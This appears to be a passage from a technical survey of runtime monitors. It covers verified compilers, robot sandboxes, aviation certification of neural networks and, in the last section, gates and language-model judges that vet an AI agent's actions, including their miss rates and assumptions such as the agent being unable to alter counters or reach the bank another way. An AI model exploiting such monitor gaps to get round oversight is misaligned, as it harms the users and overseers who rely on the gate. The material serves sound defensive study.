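Proving a whole compiler correct, as the developers of CompCert did, has usually taken several people several years. Scott and colleagues had a smaller budget and chose translation validation, in which a tool proves that each program the compiler produces matches its source, without proving the compiler correct. They built their tool, CopilotVerifier, in just under a year, but it has to run again for every new monitor.

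The proof is a bisimulation. This means that the two programs start in matching states, and that whenever one takes a step, the other can take a step with the same visible effects that leads to matching states again. For the thermostat, the states match if the array, read from the index onwards, contains the same five temperatures as the current stretch of the stream. CopilotVerifier proves three things:

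- At the start, all five temperatures are 19.5 °C in both versions.
- If the states match before a step, they match after it, whatever the sensor reads.
- In every step, both versions fire the same triggers and pass on the same average.

By induction, as in the braking example, the two versions then agree forever.

The tool can't try every combination of temperatures, so it uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. It starts the C program with t₁ to t₅ in the array and a reading r. After one step the array contains t₂ to t₅ and 0.588r − 50, and the tool works out the corresponding values from the stream definition. A solver then searches for numbers that would make the two results differ. If the solver shows there are none, the tool has proved that goal. For the thermostat, the tool must prove five goals for the starting state and 44 for the step, 30 of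 which rule out reads or writes outside the array.

Symbolic execution also finds the conditions under which a C operation has a defined result. For example, if a program adds 42 to a 32-bit signed integer x, x may be at most 2,147,483,605, because C does not define what happens when the sum is too large to store. By default, the proof fails if x could be larger. The engineer can instead declare a limit on x, of the kind nobody had written down for the horizontal bias on Ariane 5, and the tool then assumes that x stays within it.

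CopilotVerifier can also fail on a correct program. One specification reads a two-element array at positions 1 and 0 alternately, so the position is never out of range. But the proof of the step starts from arbitrary values, such as a position of 7. The engineer has to add the missing invariant by hand, which the tool then assumes without proof.

### Bugs in the compiler, and two monitors for aircraft

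When Scott and colleagues ran the tool on Copilot's own test examples, they found eight problems in Copilot, including C code that accessed memory outside an array. Another bug was in signum, which should return 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. The generated C returned 1 for zero. A monitor that used signum to tell whether an aircraft was climbing would have mistaken level flight for a climb. The developers have fixed all eight problems. Scott and colleagues think random testing could have caught some of them, but probably not some of the memory faults.

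They also applied the tool to a monitor that warns when a drone is no longer "well clear" of another aircraft. The monitor calculates how close the two will come horizontally and vertically, and how soon. It needs no history, so the generated C has no arrays to check. The only substantial goal left was to prove that both versions raise the alarm in exactly the same situations, which the solver did in less than a second.

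A second monitor flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. It warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying it, the team supplied CopilotVerifier's proof and randomised tests. They offered the tests as evidence that the monitor would not crash, and the tests and measurements of memory use as evidence that it would stay within its time and memory limits. Scott and colleagues do not report how well the monitor performed in flight.

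### What CopilotVerifier takes on trust

By default, the tool treats each floating-point operation as an unknown function. It shows that both versions apply the same functions to the same values in the same order, so they must get the same answer. This does not show that the answer is accurate or that the program never divides by zero. The method also fails if the C compiler rearranges the arithmetic. For example, if the specification divides a stream of 150s by a stream of 255s, the compiler computes 0.588 in advance, and the solver can no longer prove that the two versions agree.

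To limit this, the tool analyses code that the compiler Clang has translated with optimisations switched off. Engineers may ship a version compiled with different settings or by a different compiler, and they are responsible for making sure that this doesn't change its behaviour. CompCert could close that gap, and Scott and colleagues plan to try it again.

They also rely on the symbolic execution library, the tool's own encoding of what a Copilot specification means, and the functions that respond to a trigger, which must not overwrite the monitor's memory. This is a lot to trust for Level A software, but much less than also trusting the Copilot compiler, in which the tool has already found bugs.

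### Is it the right specification?

The thermostat proof would still succeed if an engineer had typed 81 °C instead of 18 °C. In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, Goodloe says monitor specifications should come from system requirements and assumptions that experts have validated. Writing such specifications can be difficult even for simple rules. "Do not hit a pedestrian" is too vague to monitor, while "stay five metres from anything in the vehicle's path" is precise but may not be what the expert wanted.

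Engineers can test a specification by proving theorems that should be true of it. Copilot's prover did this for a rule that keeps two aircraft apart, typically by five nautical miles. The relative position and velocity change sign when measured from the other aircraft, and the prover confirmed that the rule gives the same answer either way. Otherwise, one aircraft could accept a manoeuvre that the other rejected.

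The data a monitor needs may also be unavailable. Copilot monitors sample a program's variables at intervals, so they may miss a brief change. The separation rule needs the other aircraft's position, which arrives by radio. In Goodloe's experience, this kind of problem often delays a project and sometimes ends it.

### From a proof to a runtime check

ModelPlex addresses the narrower question of which readings would show that a real vehicle is still behaving like a model of it that engineers have proved safe.

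*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a robot driving towards an obstacle d centimetres away. The robot has a top speed V, sets its speed v at least once every ε seconds and, in the model, stops instantly. If d ≥ εV, it may set any speed up to V; otherwise it must stop. It travels at most εV before its next decision, so by induction d never falls below zero.

A monitor that checks only whether d ≥ 0 reacts too late, as with the vehicle approaching a wall. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that checking the proof's invariant (also d ≥ 0 for this robot) is no safer, because the proof guarantees nothing once the invariant is false. Their monitors instead check whether the model allows the step from the previous reading to the current one.

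A theorem prover derives the condition from the claim that some run of the model leads from the old readings to the new ones. The claim is false for some readings, so the prover can't prove it outright. But it can simplify the claim, for example by replacing "any speed" with the speed the controller actually chose, until only arithmetic on the readings remains. That arithmetic becomes the runtime check. Because every simplification is a proof step, the model allows any change in readings that passes the check.

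For the robot's controller, the condition on the new speed v⁺ is

v⁺ = 0, or both d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V

The software checks this condition before a command reaches the motors, so the controller can be any program. If the check fails, the robot stops, which always satisfies the condition.

A second check covers the physics. According to the model, t seconds after a decision the distance is exactly d − vt, but real sensors would almost never match that. The proof needs less. A robot that is moving at speed v had at least εv in front of it when it made the decision, so t seconds later the new distance d⁺ must satisfy

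d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t), with 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Suppose V is 25 cm/s and ε is 0.22 seconds, so the robot may drive if the obstacle is at least 5.5 cm away. The robot starts 6 cm away and drives at full speed. After 0.2 seconds the model predicts a distance of 1 cm, and the check accepts 0.5 cm or more. A reading of 0.3 cm triggers the alarm. The obstacle may have moved, the robot may be going too fast, or the sensor may be wrong.

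The looser condition avoids false alarms but can delay real ones. On the wet road in the opening example, this check would detect the weak brakes only when the gap was too short. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which tests each command against the worst deviation from the model that engineers consider possible. If an obstacle may approach at 10 cm/s, the robot needs 0.22 × 35 = 7.7 cm before it may drive at full speed. Engineers must set the worst deviation in advance, because no monitor can guarantee safety if reality can differ from the model without limit.

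*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with those in the Simplex architecture. ModelPlex monitors can serve the same purpose, but they come with a proof and check the physical assumptions as well as the commands. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can observe only partially.

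### VeriPhy: from the model to machine code

ModelPlex produces a formula about exact numbers, which a processor can't run as it stands. VeriPhy turns it into an executable program, with a proof for each step:

| Step | What the proof shows | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A robot that follows the rule never hits the obstacle | KeYmaera X |
| Sandbox | Any controller wrapped in the two checks is safe while the physical check passes | KeYmaera X |
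| Arithmetic | A condition that is true in 32-bit arithmetic is also true in exact arithmetic | Isabelle/HOL |
| Program | The source code, in the language CakeML, carries out the sandbox | HOL4 |
| Machine code | The compiled program behaves like the source code | HOL4 |

In the arithmetic step, VeriPhy represents each number by a lower and an upper bound. If the bounds of two numbers overlap, the program may be unable to determine which number is larger, in which case it treats the check as failed. The team also exported the proofs, which have about 200,000 steps, from KeYmaera X and rechecked them with a separate program that they had proved correct.

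Unlike CopilotVerifier, this chain doesn't depend on an unproved compiler. It still relies on parts of the provers, an arithmetic solver, and the untrusted controller being unable to overwrite the sandbox's memory. It also assumes sensor drivers report true values.

In the experiments, a small commercial robot with a laser distance sensor started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 cm/s. One controller behaved correctly and never failed the check. A deliberately faulty one sped up to the maximum near the obstacle, and the sandbox overrode it. Bohrer and colleagues report that the robot began to stop about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and came to rest 2.6 cm away. When the obstacle moved towards the robot, the robot stopped before reaching it.

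In a handful of demonstrations, the checks ran fast enough and didn't stop the robot unnecessarily early, but the team didn't measure a failure rate. The program treats each laser reading as exact, although the laser could be off by 3 cm in either direction and detected obstacles about 94% of the time. The team left a safety margin of about 3 cm for such errors, but they set its size by calibration rather than deriving it from the theorem.

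If the physical check fails, the guarantee no longer holds, and the program raises an alarm and hands control to unproved, best-effort code. In simulations with large disturbances or an obstacle that moved to cause a crash, the monitors detected the violation. The outcome is less clear. Bohrer and colleagues write that the emergency stop kept the robot safe, but they write in a graph caption that the environment caused a collision.

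The team has also used VeriPhy on a train controller. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work covered robots that follow a series of waypoints and provided a new mathematical foundation for a wider range of models.

### Proving only the part of the sky ahead

VeriPhy needs a finished proof before the robot moves, which may be impossible if the evidence of safety is itself a neural network. Engineers can train a network to act as a barrier function, in place of a formula like the one for the spacecraft. But a trained network may violate the barrier conditions in some states, and the work of checking every state grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, checking a six-dimensional space takes 10¹² points, while checking a single path through it takes about 100.

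Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore verify the network during operation. At each reading, their monitor works out every state the system could reach in the next few seconds. If any are unsafe, it checks the barrier conditions along the nearby edge of the certified region. If a condition fails, the monitor raises a warning before the system reaches that edge.

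If readings arrive every 0.1 seconds and the backup needs h seconds to make the system safe, each check must finish within 0.1 seconds and cover the next h + 0.2 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds account for the 0.1 seconds before the result is ready and the 0.1 seconds the system then relies on it, until the next result arrives.

Henzinger and colleagues simulated a satellite approaching another satellite, with barrier networks of different sizes. A conventional verifier proved two small networks safe in about 50 seconds and four minutes, refuted a larger one in 6 seconds, and had not finished with another after two hours. For the refuted network, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 approaches when looking 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead. The researchers conclude that a faulty certificate may still be good enough for part of the state space.

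A check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time, which an average can't establish. Checks may take longest near the edge of the certified region, where the monitor has the most to verify and the backup has the least time to act. The monitor also relies on a model of the satellite's motion and on known limits to its thrust. In the hybrid version of ACAS Xu, the network's unreliable regions were found before take-off, but on this satellite they would be found during flight.

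### Certifying in flight

In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) proposed that certifiers could take some of their evidence from monitoring in service. He started from an assurance case, a document that states the safety claims, the evidence and the argument that connects them. He suggested writing parts of the argument as theorems stating that the design satisfies a claim if certain assumptions hold. Software can then monitor the assumptions and the claims.

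He sees little point in monitoring the detailed requirements of each piece of software, because certified software nearly always meets them. He thinks failures come mainly from false assumptions. In August 2005, for example, the autopilot of a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, responded to essentially random data after a navigation unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty.

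That example also shows a limit of the proposal, because software can't always detect a faulty accelerometer. For such cases, Rushby suggests recording how the software behaves in tests and raising an alarm when it does something new. This resembles the railway technique of comparing execution paths. But new behaviour may only mean that the testers missed a harmless case, so he thinks it may be best just to log the behaviour.

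Monitors also can't detect that something will never happen, since it might still happen later. On the A340 whose engines ran out of fuel, the requirement was that the pumps should eventually move fuel between tanks. Rushby solves this by adding a deadline that a monitor can check, such as moving fuel at least once an hour.

Rushby would still want the usual evidence before entry into service. Engineers would have to identify the hazards, prove that the monitored conditions are enough for safety, show that the monitors work, and decide how to respond to each alarm. For a jet engine, there are only four possible responses: do nothing, reduce power, shut it down, or discharge the fire extinguisher. A diagnosis therefore only needs to be precise enough to choose among them.

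For the Boeing 777, Rushby suggests switching the autopilot to another source of air data. He argues that even a unit with identical software might keep working, because its sensors and internal state would differ slightly. Ariane 5's two units also had slightly different inputs, but both shut down. Before an aircraft relied on such a switch, engineers would have to show that the second source does not depend on the same false assumption.

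## Neural networks before the aviation authorities

A monitor backed by a proof helps an aircraft maker only if the certifier gives credit for it. Credit is an urgent question for neural networks because, under DO-178C, people write software requirements and then write code to meet them, whereas a network's behaviour comes from training data. The FAA has approved a method for certifying one small network, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has said which networks it will not accept yet.

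### One input, full coverage

As with TaxiNet, developers can't trace a network's code to requirements in the way that DO-178C expects. The program that runs one of the ACAS Xu networks, for example, is a loop of a few lines that computes one neuron after another, and the same loop would run any network of this type. The network's ability to avoid other aircraft comes from about 13,000 weights, and no engineer can say which requirement a given weight serves. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer identify this as a basic obstacle to tracing requirements into a network in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

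Coverage measurements also lose their value. The main decision in the loop is whether a neuron's weighted sum is negative. An input that gives one neuron a negative sum and another a positive one runs every line and covers both outcomes of the decision, and with 300 neurons almost any input does that. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would leave the coverage at 100%. Cofer (2023) adds that coverage can't reveal missing requirements or insufficient training data.

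The network that flies also differs from the one that developers train. They train it on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft. Small differences in arithmetic can change an output, for example when two ACAS Xu advisories have almost the same score.

### A network that suggests cruising altitudes

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function advises pilots on the best altitude to fly. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is assigned design assurance level (DAL) D. The low level was deliberate, because it let Collins and the FAA work out what evidence a network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

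They did this through an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant settle a new certification question for a particular project. Collins first submitted a white paper with three kinds of evidence, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe:

- the network's design and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings
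- test results showing that the trained network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The approved issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that novel machine-learning software can be certified under existing processes. The case supports that conclusion for functions like this one, but certification would be harder at higher assurance levels. This software was Level D, where DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing from source code to requirements, the two objectives that fit neural networks worst.

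The network also replaces an algorithm, so its developers can run the algorithm to get a reference answer for as many inputs as they like, much as researchers could compare the ACAS Xu networks with the tables. A network that detects runways in camera images has no such reference. A pilot can also reject a bad suggestion from the altitude network, but with a Level A function there may be no time for anyone to do that.

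The FAA did not require less evidence on the grounds that the network was only one component of the software. At Level D this added little work for Collins, because the only lower level is E, for which DO-178C has no objectives. The case therefore does not show how the FAA would treat a request to lower a network from Level A to Level C.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, starts with narrow functions such as Level D advice and with lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights, before gradually moving to riskier uses. The FAA will at first consider only "learned" networks, which stay fixed after training, and not "learning" ones, which keep changing in service. It prefers to replace existing methods only where they clearly fail.

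### Europe's ceiling at Level C

EASA started with general guidance rather than a single project. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, it wrote that it would initially accept only applications whose machine-learning constituents contain no Level A or B items. A constituent is one or more trained models plus the processing of their input and output data, and an item is a piece of software or hardware.

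EASA's reasons were that it had little experience of applying the guidance and that nobody had an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. Much of the difficulty probably comes from one of these objectives. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it requires applicants to give a quantified bound on how well the network performs on inputs it has never seen (its generalisation). By the calculation used for ordinary airliner software, the network would have to process 3 billion test images without error, chosen at random from the conditions in which it will operate, to give 95% confidence that its error rate is below one in a billion.

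EASA also ruled out lowering the assurance level of items within a machine-learning constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that being a small part of a larger system does not reduce the assurance a network needs. EASA will revisit both limits as experience grows.

These assurance levels are separate from EASA's "AI levels", which describe how people and the system share the work. At AI Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it works with one, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human involvement. EASA notes that even a Level 1 application could be safety-critical. So labelling a network as an assistant does not bring it under the ceiling. A pilot may also trust the assistant too much. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

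The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still some way off. EASA published its first proposal for them, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA drafted the proposal's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, and they cover assurance, human factors and ethics for AI Levels 1 and 2. EASA's terms of reference make the 2024 concept paper the basis for this rulemaking.

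A second proposal would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that the proposal was due in 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that as of 10 September 2026 the second proposal had not appeared and the first was not yet law. The comment period on the first had closed in March, but EASA had not published its responses.

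In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to AI Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

Developers are still mostly building systems that advise people. Ryan describes a cockpit system, a finalist in a competition EASA held in September, that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

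### A joint standard, still in draft

The US and European aviation authorities both accept DO-178C. The standards bodies SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE have been trying since 2019 to write an equivalent for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The draft fits between the existing guidance for whole systems and that for software and hardware. It adds a development cycle for the network, in which developers set requirements, manage the data, then train and verify the model. They must then show that the model still performs as well once it runs on the aircraft's computer.

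In *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a 2025 presentation to the FAA, the SAE International and EUROCAE working group explained that developers will not be able to use the first edition of its standard above Level C. EASA's concept paper has the same ceiling. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the working group has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. The first edition covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. The working group has left reinforcement learning for a second edition.

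The draft standard addresses formal methods, and Boeing's Steve Beland and Collins's Darren Cofer discuss their use in it in an episode of EUROCAE's video series about the standard, *AI in Aviation* (2025). The August 2025 presentation ties the safety of machine learning to measured performance and acceptable error, and mentions neither formal methods nor runtime monitoring. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring both as ways to show compliance. None of these sources establishes how much credit an applicant would get for a proof about a network or for software that monitors one at runtime.

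The FAA has a more basic objection to the draft. It thinks the standard concentrates on how developers build a network and not enough on how the finished network behaves. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about ordinary airliner software in 1993. The FAA wants requirements, and evidence that the deployed network meets them, for six characteristics:

| Characteristic | Question for the applicant |
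|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do the outputs match the expected ones in the data? |
| Behaviour | What does the network do inside and outside its intended conditions? |
| Expected error | How large are its errors likely to be in use? |
| Confidence | How good is a calculated output, in statistical terms? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output change if the input changes slightly? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover the whole range of valid inputs? |

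An average error is closer to what a passenger would want to know, but it can hide the errors that matter. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, matched the tables much less often in states that called for a turn than in other states. An applicant who reported only a single expected error would conceal that difference. The FAA also uses "unintended behaviour" to mean outputs outside the intended conditions, so the term would not cover a failure of the prototype ACAS Xu networks, which turned aircraft towards each other in encounters they were supposed to handle.

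The standard is also late. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the working group then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. EASA, which had worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking, published its first proposal more than a year before the current target date.

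### Can a Level A monitor guard a Level C network?

Both ceilings apply to the item that contains the network. That item may have a lower level than the function it serves. Suppose that an undetected wrong output from a network could crash the aircraft, but that losing the output would only be a Level C problem. If a Level A monitor reliably catches wrong outputs, DO-178C's rule on safety monitoring would let the developer build the guarded function to Level C, and the network would then be under both ceilings.

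Under EASA's ban on lowering levels, an applicant who treats the monitor and the network as items in the same constituent can't use the monitor to justify a lower level for the network. The wording is less decisive when the monitor is outside the constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a network must meet its assigned level in full, but an applicant could argue that the safety assessment should account for the monitor when assigning that level.

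EASA's 2024 concept paper suggests that, where an applicant can't fully explain a network or provide all the evidence about its training, the applicant could monitor the network's output in real time, disable it when necessary and recover with a traditional backup. EASA may require the monitor and backup to be independent of the network. It allows these measures only to make up for gaps in explanation and training evidence, not for a weak safety assessment. EASA offers monitoring as extra protection for networks it is already willing to consider, not as a way around the ceiling.

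EASA more readily accepts a similar argument for tools that organisations use on the ground. It wrote in its 2026 paper that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A proof checker meets this condition because it examines every step of a proof, whether or not the program that found the proof is reliable. A monitor seldom meets it. For example, a monitor may detect that a camera network's estimate disagrees with GPS without establishing which is right.

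The FAA has no general answer either. It prefers existing methods where they still work, so an applicant could propose the DO-178C monitoring rule and negotiate an issue paper. Research for the FAA suggests that this would not be simple. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) assesses run-time assurance for neural networks and recommends new AI-specific standards and more research into real-time monitoring.

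Industry has been more willing to rely on monitors. ASTM's F3269 standard sets out the architecture, and Cofer's team at Collins tried a version of it with TaxiNet. In 2020, the industry group that included Airbus and Boeing thought a fast enough monitor could make a machine-learning system adequately safe. This gives reason to expect applicants to ask for credit for monitors, but no trial described in these sources provides close to the evidence required for Level A.

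Even with the monitor, the network would still need its own evidence. Suppose the monitor has a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, which is about the lowest that Littlewood and Rushby think proof could support. Ignoring anything the monitor and network share, their rule then allows the network to do something dangerous at most once in 100,000 hours if dangerous events that the monitor misses are to stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing that the network meets this limit with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours of realistic operation without a dangerous error. Testing the network alone would take 10,000 times as long. A large fleet or a good simulator could reach 300,000 hours, but meeting Level C objectives would not by itself provide this evidence.

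### Steering after touchdown

In a second report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider the use of Level A neural networks in a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft straight after it lands. The networks use images of the runway from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, much as TaxiNet does. The flight management system and autopilot then steer. The system could serve as a backup if the pilots were incapacitated.

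Paul and colleagues at the GE companies build their case on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering for software such as neural networks as an alternative to the usual standards. Intent means the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs. Correctness means the product behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. Innocuity suits a network better than DO-178C's tracing does, because the applicant doesn't have to explain every weight. A monitor that blocks harmful outputs could be part of the argument for innocuity.

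The researchers had already built such an argument for a Level D function. For the harder case, they assess hazards at several levels, from the whole system down to the network, and write requirements to control those hazards. One requirement applies to the flight management system that uses the network's output. They find the approach promising but say it needs more work.

The report examines how to argue for a Level A network but does not show that one is safe enough. Paul and colleagues assumed Level A for research purposes, and their report is not FAA policy. When they chose among four possible systems, they weighted the complexity of the AI at 9, safety criticality at 1 and the maturity of existing verification evidence at 0. Those priorities are sensible for testing a form of argument, but a certifier would want the evidence that the team left out of the scoring.

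Their example also shows that a monitor cannot keep the aircraft safe simply by disabling the network. An aircraft that touches down at 130 knots (67 m/s), pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline, drifts sideways at 3.5 m/s. If it started in the middle of a 45 m runway and nothing corrected its course, it would reach the edge in about six seconds.

Paul and colleagues consider two versions of the system. In one, a person can override it, although this is little help if the pilots are unconscious. The other has no human backup, so the monitor would need another source of guidance, such as a radio beam along the runway, and a Level A controller that could follow it. The network would be most useful at airports without that guidance equipment, but there the monitor might have nothing to switch to.

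## AI agents: what a gate in front of their actions can enforce

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that uses software tools to take actions such as sending email, moving money or editing files. Such an agent can usually stop without causing harm, unlike an aircraft that has just touched down, which needs a working controller at every moment. A runtime check can therefore block an agent's bad action without a backup system to take over. The check has to come before the action because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

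Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules such a gate can enforce. The main example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money for its user under three rules:

- The total it transfers to any one recipient in a day must never exceed a cap.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.
- It must never email private data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.

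A gate can enforce the first two rules exactly. The third depends on whether text contains private data, which no simple test can determine.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps the program has taken and the one it is about to take, not on what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

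Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite step, and no later step can undo the violation. The proof follows from how a monitor works. It checks one run at a time, so the rule must apply to single runs. It has to act after a finite number of steps, so every violation must be detectable by then. And because the program may end at any moment, the monitor can't allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will correct it.

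One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, and it moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. The assistant's revocation rule works the same way, with the user's revocation in place of the file read.

Some familiar requirements are not safety properties. One is that a secret must not influence a program's output. A single run can't show whether it did, because that depends on what the output would have been with a different secret. Another is that a customer who pays must eventually get the service. This is not a safety property because, at any step, the service could still be provided later.

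Adding a deadline, as Rushby did for an aircraft's fuel pumps, turns the second requirement into a safety property, but a monitor still may not be able to enforce it. If the service must follow within an hour, a monitor can detect that the hour has passed, but it can't keep the hour from passing by stopping the program. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

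### A payment that nobody confirms

Ray's gate checks each action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. Ray requires that the gate never let the agent break the rule and never interfere with an agent that keeps it. Without the second requirement, a gate could satisfy any safety property by blocking everything.

By Ray's theorem, a gate can meet both demands only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can always determine whether the next action would break it. These conditions are also sufficient, because the gate can keep track of the actions so far and block the next one exactly when it would break the rule. An agent that follows the rule is therefore never blocked.

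The rule must be a safety property. Suppose instead that it required every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation, and the assistant proposes a payment. If the gate blocks the payment, it may be interfering with an assistant that would have sent the confirmation. If the gate allows it, the assistant may never confirm, and the gate can't reverse the payment. Ray shows that choosing at random does no better.

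An edit automaton, a type of monitor that can delay actions, gets around this by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. This works only if the payment can wait. If it can't, the simplest remedy is to change the rule to "no payment without an earlier confirmation". That is a safety property, which a gate can enforce by keeping a record of confirmed payments.

Blocking is always a safe response in Ray's model because the rules apply only to the agent's own actions. But if an agent has to keep a tank from overflowing, doing nothing may cause the overflow, so the gate would need a trusted backup.

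### The cap, one transfer at a time

For the first rule, the gate keeps a counter s for each recipient and each day, starting at zero. When the assistant proposes a transfer of v, the gate allows it only if s + v is at most the cap c, and then adds v to s. With a cap of $1,000, a day might go like this:

| Proposed transfer | Counter before | s + v | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
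| $400 to Ann | 0 | 400 | Allow | 400 |
| $350 to Ann | 400 | 750 | Allow | 750 |
| $300 to Ann | 750 | 1,050 | Block | 750 |
| $900 to Ben | 0 | 900 | Allow | 900 |
| $250 to Ann | 750 | 1,000 | Allow | 1,000 |

We can also prove by induction that no total ever exceeds the cap. The invariant is that each counter equals the amount sent to that recipient that day, and that this amount is at most c. It holds at the start, when every counter is zero. If the gate blocks a transfer, no money moves and no counter changes. If the gate allows one, the recipient's new total is s + v, which the gate has just checked is at most c, and the other counters stay the same. The invariant therefore holds after every action.

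Like the corrected braking rule, this check tests the state one step ahead. A gate that tested only the current state s would have allowed the third transfer, because Ann's counter was at 750, still within the cap. As in run-time assurance, the proof doesn't depend on how the assistant chooses its transfers.

It depends on several assumptions. Amounts can't be negative, and a trusted clock must supply the date. The assistant must not be able to alter the counters or reach the bank by another route. Schneider makes similar assumptions for every monitor and warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, and that the definition of "send" must include them all. The bank must also carry out transfers exactly as approved. If it carries out one transfer twice, the real total can exceed the cap while the counter stays below it.

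Engineers may want to check a set of rules before using it, for example to find a rule that can never block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. Rules with two such counters can imitate any computer program, so checking them is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

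The cap rule avoids this problem because its counters only go up and the gate compares them only with a fixed number. With a cap of $1,000, an analyser can treat all totals above the cap as one value, which leaves 1,002 values to check if amounts are in whole dollars. The analyser also needs to follow only one recipient, because the recipients' counters don't affect each other.

### When another model has to judge

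For the third rule, the gate can check whether the recipient is on the approved list. Checking whether an email contains private data is harder because nobody can write down an exact test for it, just as nobody could write one for Goodloe's monitor to recognise a Persian cat. Ray therefore uses a second language model as a judge, which gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. The gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold.

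The gate will now miss some violations and block some harmless actions. Lowering its threshold for blocking reduces misses but increases false blocks.

Ray simulates a judge whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless actions and 2.5 for violations. A gate using this judge has to block 20% of harmless actions to miss only 5% of violations, and 43% to miss only 1%. If an agent attempts 20 violations and the chance that any of them gets through must stay below 5%, the gate can miss only about one in 400 and has to block 62% of harmless actions.

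The Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics shows that, for a given source of information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate. No other way of using the same score can lower that limit. Better information, such as a second judge's score or the messages that led up to the action, might lower it.

Developers can still get a limited guarantee. They collect n known violations, have the judge score them, and choose a target miss rate τ. Ray sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is τ(n + 1) rounded down. If violations that occur in use resemble the collected ones, the gate misses at most a fraction τ of them on average.

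With 17 examples and a target of 5%, the calculation gives 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. No score can then serve as the threshold, so the gate blocks everything. To avoid this, the developers need at least 19 examples, or 399 if the 5% has to cover 20 actions together. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over the samples they might have collected, so a particular gate can do worse.

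### Twenty-three judges

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were things an attacker might want the agent to do. Given one of each at random, the judges rated the attacker's instruction as riskier between 66% and 86% of the time, counting ties as half. Larger models were not consistently better.

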